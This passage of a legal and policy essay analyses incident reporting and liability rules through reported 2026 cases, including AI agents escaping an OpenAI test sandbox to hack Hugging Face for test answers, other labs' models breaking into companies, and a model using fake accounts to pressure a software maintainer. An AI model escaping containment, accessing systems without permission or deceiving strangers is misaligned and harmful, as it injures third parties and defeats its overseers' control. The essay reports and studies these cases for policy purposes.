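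Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, five days after it began, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and the company announced its role on July 21. OpenAI led the investigation and hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its account. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, examined the models' behaviour separately and published their findings in August. All three outside organizations depended on OpenAI for access.

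In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. But the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 didn't know how significant the earlier activity was, and testing resumed after repairs. Important safety information had failed to reach the people who needed it, as happened between United and TWA, but this time within a single company. If OpenAI had been required to report the May episode as a near miss, someone would have had to explain what the agent was doing, which might have led the company to stop the tests in time.

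California law probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the only reporting category that might apply is the one for deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes the kind of test that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, are less sure, because the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. They still doubt that the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Their reading fits the wording of the law better, but a developer could cite either reading to justify not reporting.

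The EU's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches seems to fit better. But the AI Act does not cover models used only for research before they reach the market, and an internal research model did most of the damage. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, so the company may have had to report that model's actions to the AI Office.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but does not think the work is finished. The law may be strong as a requirement to publish safety plans, but it did not guarantee that California would learn about one of the most important AI incidents so far.

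### Anthropic's test runs

Anthropic found the four break-ins by its models when it searched its records after the Hugging Face news. The oldest happened in January, about eight months before outsiders learned of it. Anthropic investigated the break-ins before giving METR access.

These cases fit the state definition even less well than OpenAI's did. Nobody was injured, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment by its models. Data-breach laws wouldn't fill the gap, because they generally require the organisation that held the stolen data to report the breach, and two of Anthropic's first three victims hadn't noticed anything.

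When KQED covered the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed containment failures. KQED noted that the other developers' silence did not prove they had had none. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. None of these developers had been required to disclose the incidents.

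### The UK test and the Philadelphia tip

During the UK AI Security Institute's July test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported and investigated the episode, and published its findings in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. It said no harm had resulted. Anthropic published its own assessment.

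In this case, a government body was investigating its own test. An independent board would be useful here for the same reason the NTSB is useful when the FAA has made a mistake. The model had plainly deceived a stranger, but SB 53's duty to report deception applies only when a model deceives its developer.

The last case was much smaller. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Anthropic found the tip in its own records but took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The public learned of it on October 9, when Anthropic published a review of unintended actions by its models. No independent body is known to have investigated.

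A false tip that wastes no police time hardly needs a federal investigation, but a detective might have followed this one up and questioned an innocent person about a murder. None of the AI laws required Anthropic to warn the police. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, so this one may have been too small for the state laws to cover.

### What an AI investigation board would need

A legislature that wanted something like the NTSB for AI would first have to decide which events developers must report. Arnold and Llerena suggest choosing those most likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological abilities, and security failures. These categories are sensible but too vague for a company lawyer who has to decide quickly whether to report an event. A workable list might include any unauthorised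 entry by a model into someone else's system, any escape from a closed test environment, any theft of weights and any serious injury, whether or not further harm follows. The Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's four break-ins and OpenAI's warning sign in May would all qualify.

The board could not investigate everything, since Anthropic's search of its own transcripts alone flagged millions as suspicious. The NTSB handles a milder version of this problem by sorting its cases. In 2025 its members voted on only 18 investigation reports and left another 1,418 to staff. An AI board could likewise receive a short notice of every listed event, look briefly at most of them and fully investigate perhaps five or ten a year. Arnold and Llerena would let developers report less urgent events periodically, so that engineers can deal with the problem first.

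The board would need legal powers to demand records, enter premises and question staff. METR had none of these in its investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. A company would often be least willing to answer the most important questions, such as whether anyone had seen a similar incident before, or how long the attack continued before staff noticed. But the board should not be able to impose fines. If it finds that a developer broke the law, a regulator can open a separate case and gather its own evidence.

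Evidence can disappear quickly. The cockpit voice recorder on the Alaska Airlines aircraft kept only two hours of sound, and it recorded over the accident before anyone switched it off. In early July, OpenAI's repairs to a damaged internal service erased messages that its agents had left there. The law could require developers to log everything their agents do, keep the logs for a year, and stop deleting anything relevant as soon as they discover a listed event. They should also preserve the exact version of the model, its instructions and its tools. After the attack, OpenAI isolated and encrypted the research model instead of deleting it.

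If the model involved in an incident has been preserved, investigators can rerun the incident, which the NTSB cannot do with a plane crash. The UK institute replayed its July scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real and unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, so its behaviour cannot be explained by its not knowing that a real person was involved. Replays have to run in a sealed environment, and a replayed model may recognise that it is being tested.

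Forty technical staff would cost about $14 million a year at IFP's estimate of $350,000 each, less than a tenth of the NTSB's budget. The board could get more expertise through a party system, in which the developer's engineers help interpret the logs. It should include the victims too, since Hugging Face understood its own servers better than OpenAI did. Rival developers would be harder to include because they could learn trade secrets.

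The board should be separate from any agency that tests or licenses models. If CAISI approved a model that later attacked a hospital, CAISI should not decide whether its own test was good enough.

Finally, the board has to publish its findings. It could release basic facts within 30 days and a full report within a year, and issue urgent warnings in between, as the NTSB did after the Washington collision. It would hold back details of software flaws until someone had fixed them. Regulators and developers should have to reply publicly to each recommendation. Under current laws, state officials will receive reports, but Arnold and Llerena warn that information is worth little if it stays in an agency with limited authority.

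### Whether reporting discourages candour

Developers could reasonably object that compulsory reporting makes people less honest. An engineer who knows that a worrying message could end up with the government, and later in court, may not write it. A company may also stop looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena point out that if only a formal risk assessment triggers a duty to report, and the law sets no minimum for these assessments, a developer has a reason to do fewer. Anthropic might never have disclosed its break-ins if it hadn't searched its records so thoroughly.

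One alternative is to leave the matter to the industry. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. But the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the agreement works or whether members use it. The agreement evidently did not prompt Anthropic to search its records before Hugging Face went public.

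The history of aviation reporting suggests that fear of punishment deters people more than the act of reporting does. Pilots distrusted the FAA's reporting system but came to use NASA's in large numbers. An AI board could copy this by letting employees report near misses in confidence to a body that cannot punish them. California already has a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, where developers and the public can report critical safety incidents. Accepting reports of near misses too would make it more useful.

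Even if individuals are given confidentiality, the company should still have to report serious events. Pilots who ignore a hazard risk their own lives, but most of the harm from a developer's mistake may fall on strangers. The penalty for hiding an incident also has to exceed the cost of reporting it. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a developer that expected to lose $20 million in business by reporting an incident would save money by hiding it, even if it knew it would be caught.

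Congress could also keep the board's conclusions about causes out of damages suits, as it did for the NTSB. This would disadvantage people harmed by AI more than it does the families of crash victims, because far fewer independent experts can explain why a model misbehaved. People suing over an attack like the one on Hugging Face would have to pay for that analysis themselves. The board could reduce the cost by publishing the logs and test results in enough detail for another expert to analyze the cause. The law should make clear that this factual record is admissible in court.

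## Choosing the liability rule

Even with a complete record of an accident, a court needs a rule for deciding whether the developer has to pay. It could apply negligence, product liability or strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. It could also borrow a rule from employment law and hold a company liable for the wrongs of its AI agent, as it would for an employee's.

Two invented cases help compare these four rules. In the misuse case, a customer tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because surgery is delayed. In the escaped-agent case, the developer tells an agent to attack a test network, but the agent reaches the internet and shuts down the same hospital's computers. The patient's family suffers the same loss in both cases, but the escaped-agent case has no criminal to blame.

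### The Hand formula

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had gone ashore. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand, who had also written the 1932 ruling about the tugboat without a radio, expressed reasonable care as a comparison. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

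*B < P × L*

where *B* is the cost (or burden) of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. Hand concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so *P* should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. Suppose a developer is about to run a batch of hacking tests. Without precautions, there is a 2% chance that an agent will escape and do $10 million of damage to outsiders. Sealing the test network and checking the seal would cost $30,000 and reduce the chance to 0.5%. That prevents $150,000 of damage on average (1.5% × $10 million), so a developer that skips it is negligent. Paying engineers to watch every run would cost another $400,000 and reduce the chance to 0.1%. That prevents only $40,000 of damage on average, so the developer can leave it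 out without being negligent.

If an escape could instead do $200 million of damage, the engineers would prevent $800,000 of damage on average, and the developer would have to hire them. Nobody can estimate such figures for a new model with much confidence. In practice, judges and juries seldom do this calculation. They hear from experts and look at what similar companies do, although the tugboat ruling shows that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

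Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey reviewed the existing US rules in 2024 for RAND, a research organisation. They concluded that developers already face a substantial risk of liability if they don't take adequate precautions when they build, store, test or release advanced models. The liability can extend to harm done by someone who steals or misuses a model. Developers can reduce the risk by following the industry's best safety practices. But the three researchers also found considerable uncertainty about how courts would apply old rules to AI.

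Negligence law also has a gap that matters for cyberattacks. American courts readily award damages for injuries and damaged property, but they often refuse to compensate purely financial losses. The dead patient's family could bring a negligence claim, but a company whose only loss was the cost of spending a month investigating an intrusion might not be able to.

### How much risky activity a company carries out

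Even after the developer seals its network, each batch of tests has a 0.5% chance of causing $10 million in damage, or $50,000 on average. Under negligence, a careful developer doesn't have to pay for that damage, so it has no financial reason to consider it when deciding how many batches to run.

Suppose the most useful batch is worth $200,000 to the developer, after computing costs and precautions, and each further batch is worth less:

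| Batch | Value to the developer | Average harm to others | Value minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| 2 | $120,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| 3 | $70,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| 4 | $40,000 | $50,000 | −$10,000 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $50,000 | −$40,000 |

Under negligence, the developer runs all five batches, because each one is worth something to it. Together they are worth $440,000 and cause $250,000 of harm on average, which leaves society $190,000 better off. Under strict liability, the developer pays an average of $50,000 for each batch's harm and stops after the third, which leaves society $240,000 better off.

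Shavell made this argument in 1980. A court could in theory find a developer negligent for running the fourth batch, but it would have to know what that batch was worth to the developer. Courts usually look at how a company ran a test, and hardly ever at whether it ran too many.

Strict liability can also discourage worthwhile activity. Suppose the fourth batch would find a software flaw, and fixing the flaw would be worth $20,000 to other companies. The batch would then be worth $60,000 in total and should go ahead. But the developer would gain only $40,000 and pay $50,000 in damages on average, so it would cancel the batch. This is a concern for security research, which often helps people who don't pay for it. Victims may also take less care if someone else always pays, which is why courts often reduce damages for a careless victim.

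### Gabriel Weil's case for strict liability

According to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges often follow, an activity such as blasting qualifies for strict liability if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

More than a billion people use AI, so a court would probably not call running a chatbot uncommon. But only a few companies test frontier models' hacking abilities with the safeguards switched off. Whether a court considers an activity uncommon could therefore depend on how broadly the judge describes it.

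Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Victims in negligence cases usually have to name a precaution the developer should have taken. Weil points out that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so a developer could follow every known precaution, release a dangerous model and owe nothing. Under strict liability, a developer has to pay if its model causes harm, so it has a reason to look for better precautions or delay the release. Weil thinks courts could make this change themselves by treating the training and release of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous.

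Ordinary damages can't deter a developer from risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt it or leave no courts to award damages. Weil calls such risks uninsurable and proposes adding punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a smaller accident shows that a developer was running such a risk.

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 million. It also has a 1% chance of a related accident that does $50 million in damage. If a court adds $1 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer expects to pay an extra $10 million (1% × $1 billion), equal to the expected loss from the catastrophe. Weil would concentrate the extra damages on accidents whose prevention would also reduce the larger danger. An agent's escape might qualify, but a chatbot's false refund promise would not.

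The weakness of this method is that no jury could tell whether the chance of catastrophe was one in a million or one in 100,000, and at one in 100,000 the right award would be $10 billion. The method also faces two legal obstacles. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement that Weil would drop. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in this example is twenty times the compensation. Legislatures could remove the conduct requirement more easily than the constitutional limit.

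Weil's argument for ordinary strict liability doesn't depend on these estimates, because a court would only have to measure harm that had already happened.

### Product liability for AI

For most AI harms, product liability would work much like negligence, although it sounds stricter. The law is strictest on *manufacturing defects*, where one item differs from its intended design, such as a ladder with a faulty rung. Copies of a model are normally identical, so claims about AI will mostly concern the design or missing warnings.

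The Brookings Institution's *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* gives the example of an AI system that looks for abnormalities in MRI scans. If the system is unreliable on low-resolution images and the maker doesn't tell doctors, a misdiagnosed patient could sue over the failure to warn. If the system keeps learning after its sale, and gets better at finding some abnormalities but much worse at finding others, the patient could claim a design defect.

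For design defects, courts often use a *risk-utility test*. They consider whether another design would have reduced the danger without making the product much less useful or needlessly expensive. This test is close to the Hand formula, with the alternative design as the precaution. It still helps the victim, because the court examines the product and doesn't need to decide which employee was careless. In California, once a victim shows that the design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

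The maker of an AI system is responsible when people use it in ways the maker could reasonably foresee, but not for every misuse. The Brookings paper compares someone who uses a system in clearly inappropriate ways to a driver who goes at twice the speed limit and then blames the carmaker. But a maker can't avoid responsibility by blaming the algorithm for learning something harmful, because the maker advertised and charged for that ability to learn.

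### Chatbots as products and as speech

Product liability traditionally covers physical goods. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had identified using an encyclopaedia. A federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product, partly because such lawsuits could discourage publishing. If courts treat a chatbot's answers like the contents of that book, injured users can't bring product liability claims over them, and the First Amendment, which protects free speech, may block other claims too.

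*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major test. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case.

Judge Anne Conway let most of the lawsuit continue in May 2025. She ruled that the app was a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. This distinction is sensible because a court can require an age check without deciding what a chatbot may say. But it is hard to apply when a chatbot encourages a lonely teenager to keep talking, because the company could describe that as expression and the family could describe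 it as a design meant to hold attention.

On free speech, Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Character Technologies could still argue that its users had a right to receive the output. The company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeals court reviewed either ruling. *Garcia* is therefore a useful but weak precedent that other judges don't have to follow.

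*Raine v. OpenAI* raises similar questions in a California state court. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They claim negligence as well as product liability for defective design and failure to warn.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer, saying that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had got around its protections and broken its terms of use. The misuse argument looks weak, because OpenAI could foresee that some users would talk about suicide. A month earlier, it had estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The repeated referrals are better evidence for OpenAI,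 at least on whether it took reasonable care.

These claims have multiplied. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They coordinated and share lawyers but filed separately, so courts could reach different conclusions about very similar facts. The states say OpenAI's chatbot harms children and has coached people to kill themselves or others (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says it has built in protections for children. The European Union has avoided the argument over whether software is a product, because its new Product Liability Directive expressly counts it as one.

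### Responsibility like an employer's

If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist on the way to a customer, the driver's employer has to pay, even if it hired, trained and supervised the driver well. It usually doesn't have to pay if the driver was using the van for a private trip. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer".

A similar rule for AI would make a company pay when its AI agent does something that would be wrongful if a person did it. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) that a company should not owe less care because it has replaced a person with an AI agent. This is persuasive. If Air Canada has to compensate customers for a human agent's careless promise, it should also have to compensate them when a chatbot makes the promise.

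The rule is less strict than the one for blasting, since an employer is not liable if the employee did nothing wrong. A court would compare the agent's conduct with that of a reasonable person, usually without having to examine how the developer trained the model. An agent that broke into a hospital's computers would plainly fall short of that standard.

A court would also have to decide which company is the employer. For a customer-service chatbot, it would probably be the deployer, which chooses the agent's task and benefits from its work. A developer would be the employer only when it runs the agent itself. The court would then have to decide whether the agent was still doing its job when it caused the harm. An employer is usually liable if a driver speeds to make a delivery, but not if the driver takes the van to the beach. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to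 the test they were taking, which is more like speeding because they were still trying to complete their task.

### *LASST v. OpenAI*

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI over that attack in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29, 2026. According to CNBC, this was apparently the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm by AI systems that had escaped its control (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

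LASST relies on California's computer-crime law, which forbids accessing a computer system "knowingly and without permission" or causing such access. This avoids the problem of financial losses in negligence law, because unauthorised access is itself illegal. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant".

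"Knowingly" is the hard part to prove. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff or officers knew about the access or deliberately avoided knowing. LASST points out that OpenAI switched off the agents' cyber safeguards and gave them tasks that they couldn't solve in the intended way. OpenAI also took a compromised internal tool offline on July 5 and resumed testing two days later. This is good evidence of carelessness, but a company can know that its test is risky without knowing that its agents are inside someone else's servers.

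An employer-like rule might help LASST. A company is normally assumed to know what its employees learn in their work. The complaint quotes METR's finding that some agents, in their reasoning, described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". If a court treated the agents' knowledge as OpenAI's own, LASST could meet the knowledge requirement. But that would be a big step, because the court would first have to decide whether a model can "know" something in the sense that a criminal law requires.

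### The ban on blaming the AI

California bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule, Civil Code section 1714.46, was enacted in 2025 as AB 316 and took effect on January 1, 2026.

In the escaped-agent case, this would stop the developer from arguing that the agent, rather than the company, had attacked the hospital. The law leaves other defences in place, including arguments about what caused the harm and whether the developer could have foreseen it, so the developer wouldn't be automatically liable. It could still say that nobody could have predicted the agent's behaviour, which may persuade a jury for much the same reasons as blaming the agent would.

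The law helps LASST less than the complaint suggests. Preventing OpenAI from blaming its agents doesn't prove that OpenAI knew what they were doing. The section also refers to harm to the person suing, but the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST.

### Standing and the remedy

LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, so it has to show that it suffered a loss itself. The law lets a private organisation challenge illegal business practices only if those practices caused it to lose money or property. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to explain the attack to regulators, civil society groups and the public.

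The California Supreme Court accepted this kind of argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The association had spent staff time helping doctors deal with an insurer's policy, and the court held that such time can count as lost money or property if it wasn't spent preparing the lawsuit. LASST's claim is weaker because LASST has no members who were affected by the attack, and because OpenAI can say that briefing people about AI accidents is LASST's normal work. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said that Hugging Face was the obvious company to bring a lawsuit but hadn't acted.

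LASST wants an injunction that would bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. It doesn't ask for damages, which the Unfair Competition Law doesn't give private plaintiffs. The injunction would add little protection if it only required OpenAI to obey existing law, and OpenAI could answer another accidental escape by saying it hadn't known. An order to seal and monitor test networks would protect more. OpenAI called the attack a serious incident, said it had taken steps in response, and called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

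### California's own lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the same attack. A state official doesn't have to show a personal loss, so this case avoids LASST's problem with standing.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta makes two main claims: that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control of its tests, and that it created a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as clean air. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. He says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

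Stanciuc (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that the state wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits and pay fines of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the fines would total only $200,000. They could be far larger if a court counted violations differently, for example by the number of people OpenAI misled. An order to change its practices would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

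Public nuisance law fits this risk because a court can act before a catastrophe and doesn't need to trace each victim's loss. California used it successfully against makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. But the doctrine is vague, and courts disagree about how far it extends. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million nuisance award against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson because it thought the claim went too far beyond the doctrine's traditional uses.

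OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. That may be a fair complaint about the attorney general's choice of target, but the tugboat ruling shows that it is a weak defence. If every lab knew that agents could escape, OpenAI would also find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

### Dean Ball's case against liability for misuse

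None of the lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack involves a customer who wanted to do harm, but other cases do. Bot Mutiny reports that British Columbia sued OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, alleging that the company could have prevented it by warning police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleges that ChatGPT has aided mass shooters.

Dean Ball, who wrote *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* and has advised the White House, opposes making developers pay for misuse. Ball compares AI to the telephone and electricity networks. A person who loses money to a telephone fraudster can't sue the phone company. An electricity company has to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not if a customer uses its electricity to commit a crime. If developers had to pay for misuse, they might restrict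 useful models, and juries would decide how much safety a general-purpose technology needs.

Ball would protect developers from misuse claims if they met a certified private standard, but they would lose that protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. They could still face lawsuits if their own agent escaped and hurt a stranger. Ball and Weil therefore agree that a victim should be able to sue in that case, though they disagree about much else.

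The telephone comparison is weak in one respect, because a phone company carries calls without listening to them, whereas an AI developer's system reads each request and writes the reply. A closer comparison may be a locksmith who opens a front door for a stranger. The locksmith can't prevent every burglary, but should at least ask whether the stranger lives there.

Negligence can deal with this without making the developer pay for everything a criminal does. Suppose a better filter would cost $2 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $500 million attack from 2% to 1%. The filter would prevent an average of $5 million in damage a year, so a developer that left it out would be negligent. Even with the filter, the expected damage would be $5 million a year. Strict liability would make the developer pay for that too, while negligence would leave the loss with the victims unless the attacker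 could pay, which is unlikely.

### The rules applied to the two hospital cases

The table gives the likely result for the developer under each rule. Courts have decided too few AI cases for any of these results to be certain.

| Rule | Customer attacks the hospital | Agent escapes from a test |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Pays if reasonable safeguards would have prevented the attack | Pays if reasonable containment would have prevented the escape |
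| Product liability | Pays if weak safeguards made the model's design defective | Probably doesn't pay, because it hadn't sold or released anything |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Unclear, because a customer chose to commit a crime | Pays |
| Employer-like responsibility | Usually doesn't pay, because the agent was working for the customer | Pays if the agent was still pursuing its task |

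Negligence is the best starting point for misuse. The developer can improve its filters but can't control what customers want, and holding it liable for every crime could lead it to restrict models that mostly do good. Product liability should apply as well, since weak safeguards are a defect in the product.

Strict liability suits the escaped agent better. The developer chose to run the test, controlled the network and could have run fewer tests. The hospital didn't know the test existed and could do little about it. An employer-like rule would usually give the same result with a smaller change to the law, so a cautious court might prefer it. But it could fail if an agent abandoned its task for something entirely different, which may be the most dangerous case.

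### Liability proposals in Congress

Congress was considering several liability proposals by autumn 2026. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, arguing that it would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. A week later, a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

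An earlier Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. Victims could sue over a defective design or a missing warning without first arguing, as Garcia did, that an app is a product. The bill would be less useful against a developer whose agent escaped before release.

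The SAFE AI Act draft is aimed at that problem. Its liability clause covers a model's unintended actions against third parties, so Hugging Face could use such a rule without proving that OpenAI knew about the intrusion. The Raines probably could not use it, because Adam was a user, not a third party. It also wouldn't clearly help the patient in the misuse case, because the model did what the customer wanted.

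The clause's final wording would have to specify whether a developer can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. If it can, the clause would add little to negligence law. The clause would also need to cover financial losses, because the organisations that agents broke into in 2026 mostly suffered stolen data and lost staff time, not injuries or broken equipment.

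## Proving who caused the harm and dividing the damages

Whichever liability rule applies, victims have to prove their case. In a negligence claim, they must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that this caused the harm, and how much they lost. In a product liability claim, they must show a defect instead of a careless act.

Suppose a woman asks the chatbot on a pharmacy's website whether she can take a new painkiller with her blood thinner. The chatbot wrongly says yes, and she spends two weeks in hospital with internal bleeding. A developer trained the model, a software firm turned it into a chatbot for pharmacies, and the pharmacy put it on its website.

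### Where the proof breaks down

The patient can prove her loss with hospital bills and payslips. A defect is harder to prove, because one wrong answer doesn't make a chatbot defective. Human pharmacists make mistakes too, so a court has to decide how many errors the public should tolerate. The companies may be the only ones who know how many the chatbot makes.

She also has to prove what the chatbot told her. If she didn't save the conversation and the pharmacy kept no logs, she can ask the question again, but the answer may differ because chatbots generate their words partly at random. If an expert asks it 200 times and gets the wrong answer six times, this shows that the chatbot can make the mistake but doesn't prove that it did so on the day she asked. The developer may also have replaced the model before the expert tests it.

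Even with a full transcript, nobody may be able to explain why the system gave that answer. The cause could be the model's training, the software firm's instructions or the pharmacy's outdated list of medicines, and each company has a reason to blame the other two. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* gives a similar example, in which a Southeast Asian firm builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. The local firm's responsibility is fairly clear, but the law on the foreign developer's responsibility is unsettled.

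In a negligence case, the patient must also show that better precautions would have protected her. Suppose the chatbot injures 100 patients a year, and a filter that the developer left out would have prevented 40 of those injuries. American courts usually require each patient to show that the missing precaution more likely than not caused her harm. The chance for each patient is 40%, so all 100 lose, and the developer pays nothing for the 40 injuries it could have prevented. If the filter would have prevented 60, all 100 could win, and the developer would pay for 40 injuries that it couldn't have prevented. Paying every patient 40% or 60% of her loss would make the developer's total payment match the harm it could have prevented, but courts mostly reserve that approach for special cases, such as a doctor's late diagnosis of cancer.

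### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union has rewritten its product liability law partly to deal with these problems. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires member states to bring their national laws into line with it by December 9, 2026. It covers products that first go on the market or into use from that date, while a 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. Victims have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

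Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet. The recitals (explanatory notes) of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the final draft of the same law, specifically include AI systems and treat their providers as manufacturers.

Information is still not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against an Austrian woman who had followed a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours, when the writer had meant minutes. The pharmacy could argue that its chatbot, too, only gave bad information, and European courts will have to decide whether that is right. It seems the weaker view, because a chatbot composes its answer while the customer is using it and, according to the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution".

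Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damaged property, unless they used it only for work, and for lost data that they didn't use for work. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, privacy violations or discrimination. The patient could claim her medical costs and lost wages, but a European customer in Jake Moffatt's position could not use the directive to recover an airfare. A company like Hugging Face could not use it to recover its losses from a break-in.

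### Defects and later updates

A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use and misuse it, who its users are, and whether it keeps learning after release. A warning can't make a dangerous product safe, so a line under the chat window saying the chatbot makes mistakes would not protect the pharmacy. Releasing a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective.

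Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. That defence no longer works for software the manufacturer still controls, including any software it can update. The manufacturer can be liable for a bad update or for failing to supply one needed for safety, but not if the owner refused to install the needed update. A developer that hosts its own model keeps this control for as long as the service runs.

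A large enough update legally makes the software a new product. A chatbot launched in 2025 could therefore come under the new directive after a major change in 2027. The change would also restart the ten-year period after which claims normally expire. Within that period, victims have three years to sue once they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The ten-year period is extended to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

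Manufacturers keep a *development risk defence*, which means they don't have to pay if the most advanced scientific knowledge available while they controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. This defence wouldn't help in the pharmacy case, because someone could have tested the chatbot on common pairs of medicines. It might help a developer whose agent did something nobody had thought to test for. But according to the recitals, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour, and courts will have to reconcile this with the defence.

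### Disclosure and presumptions

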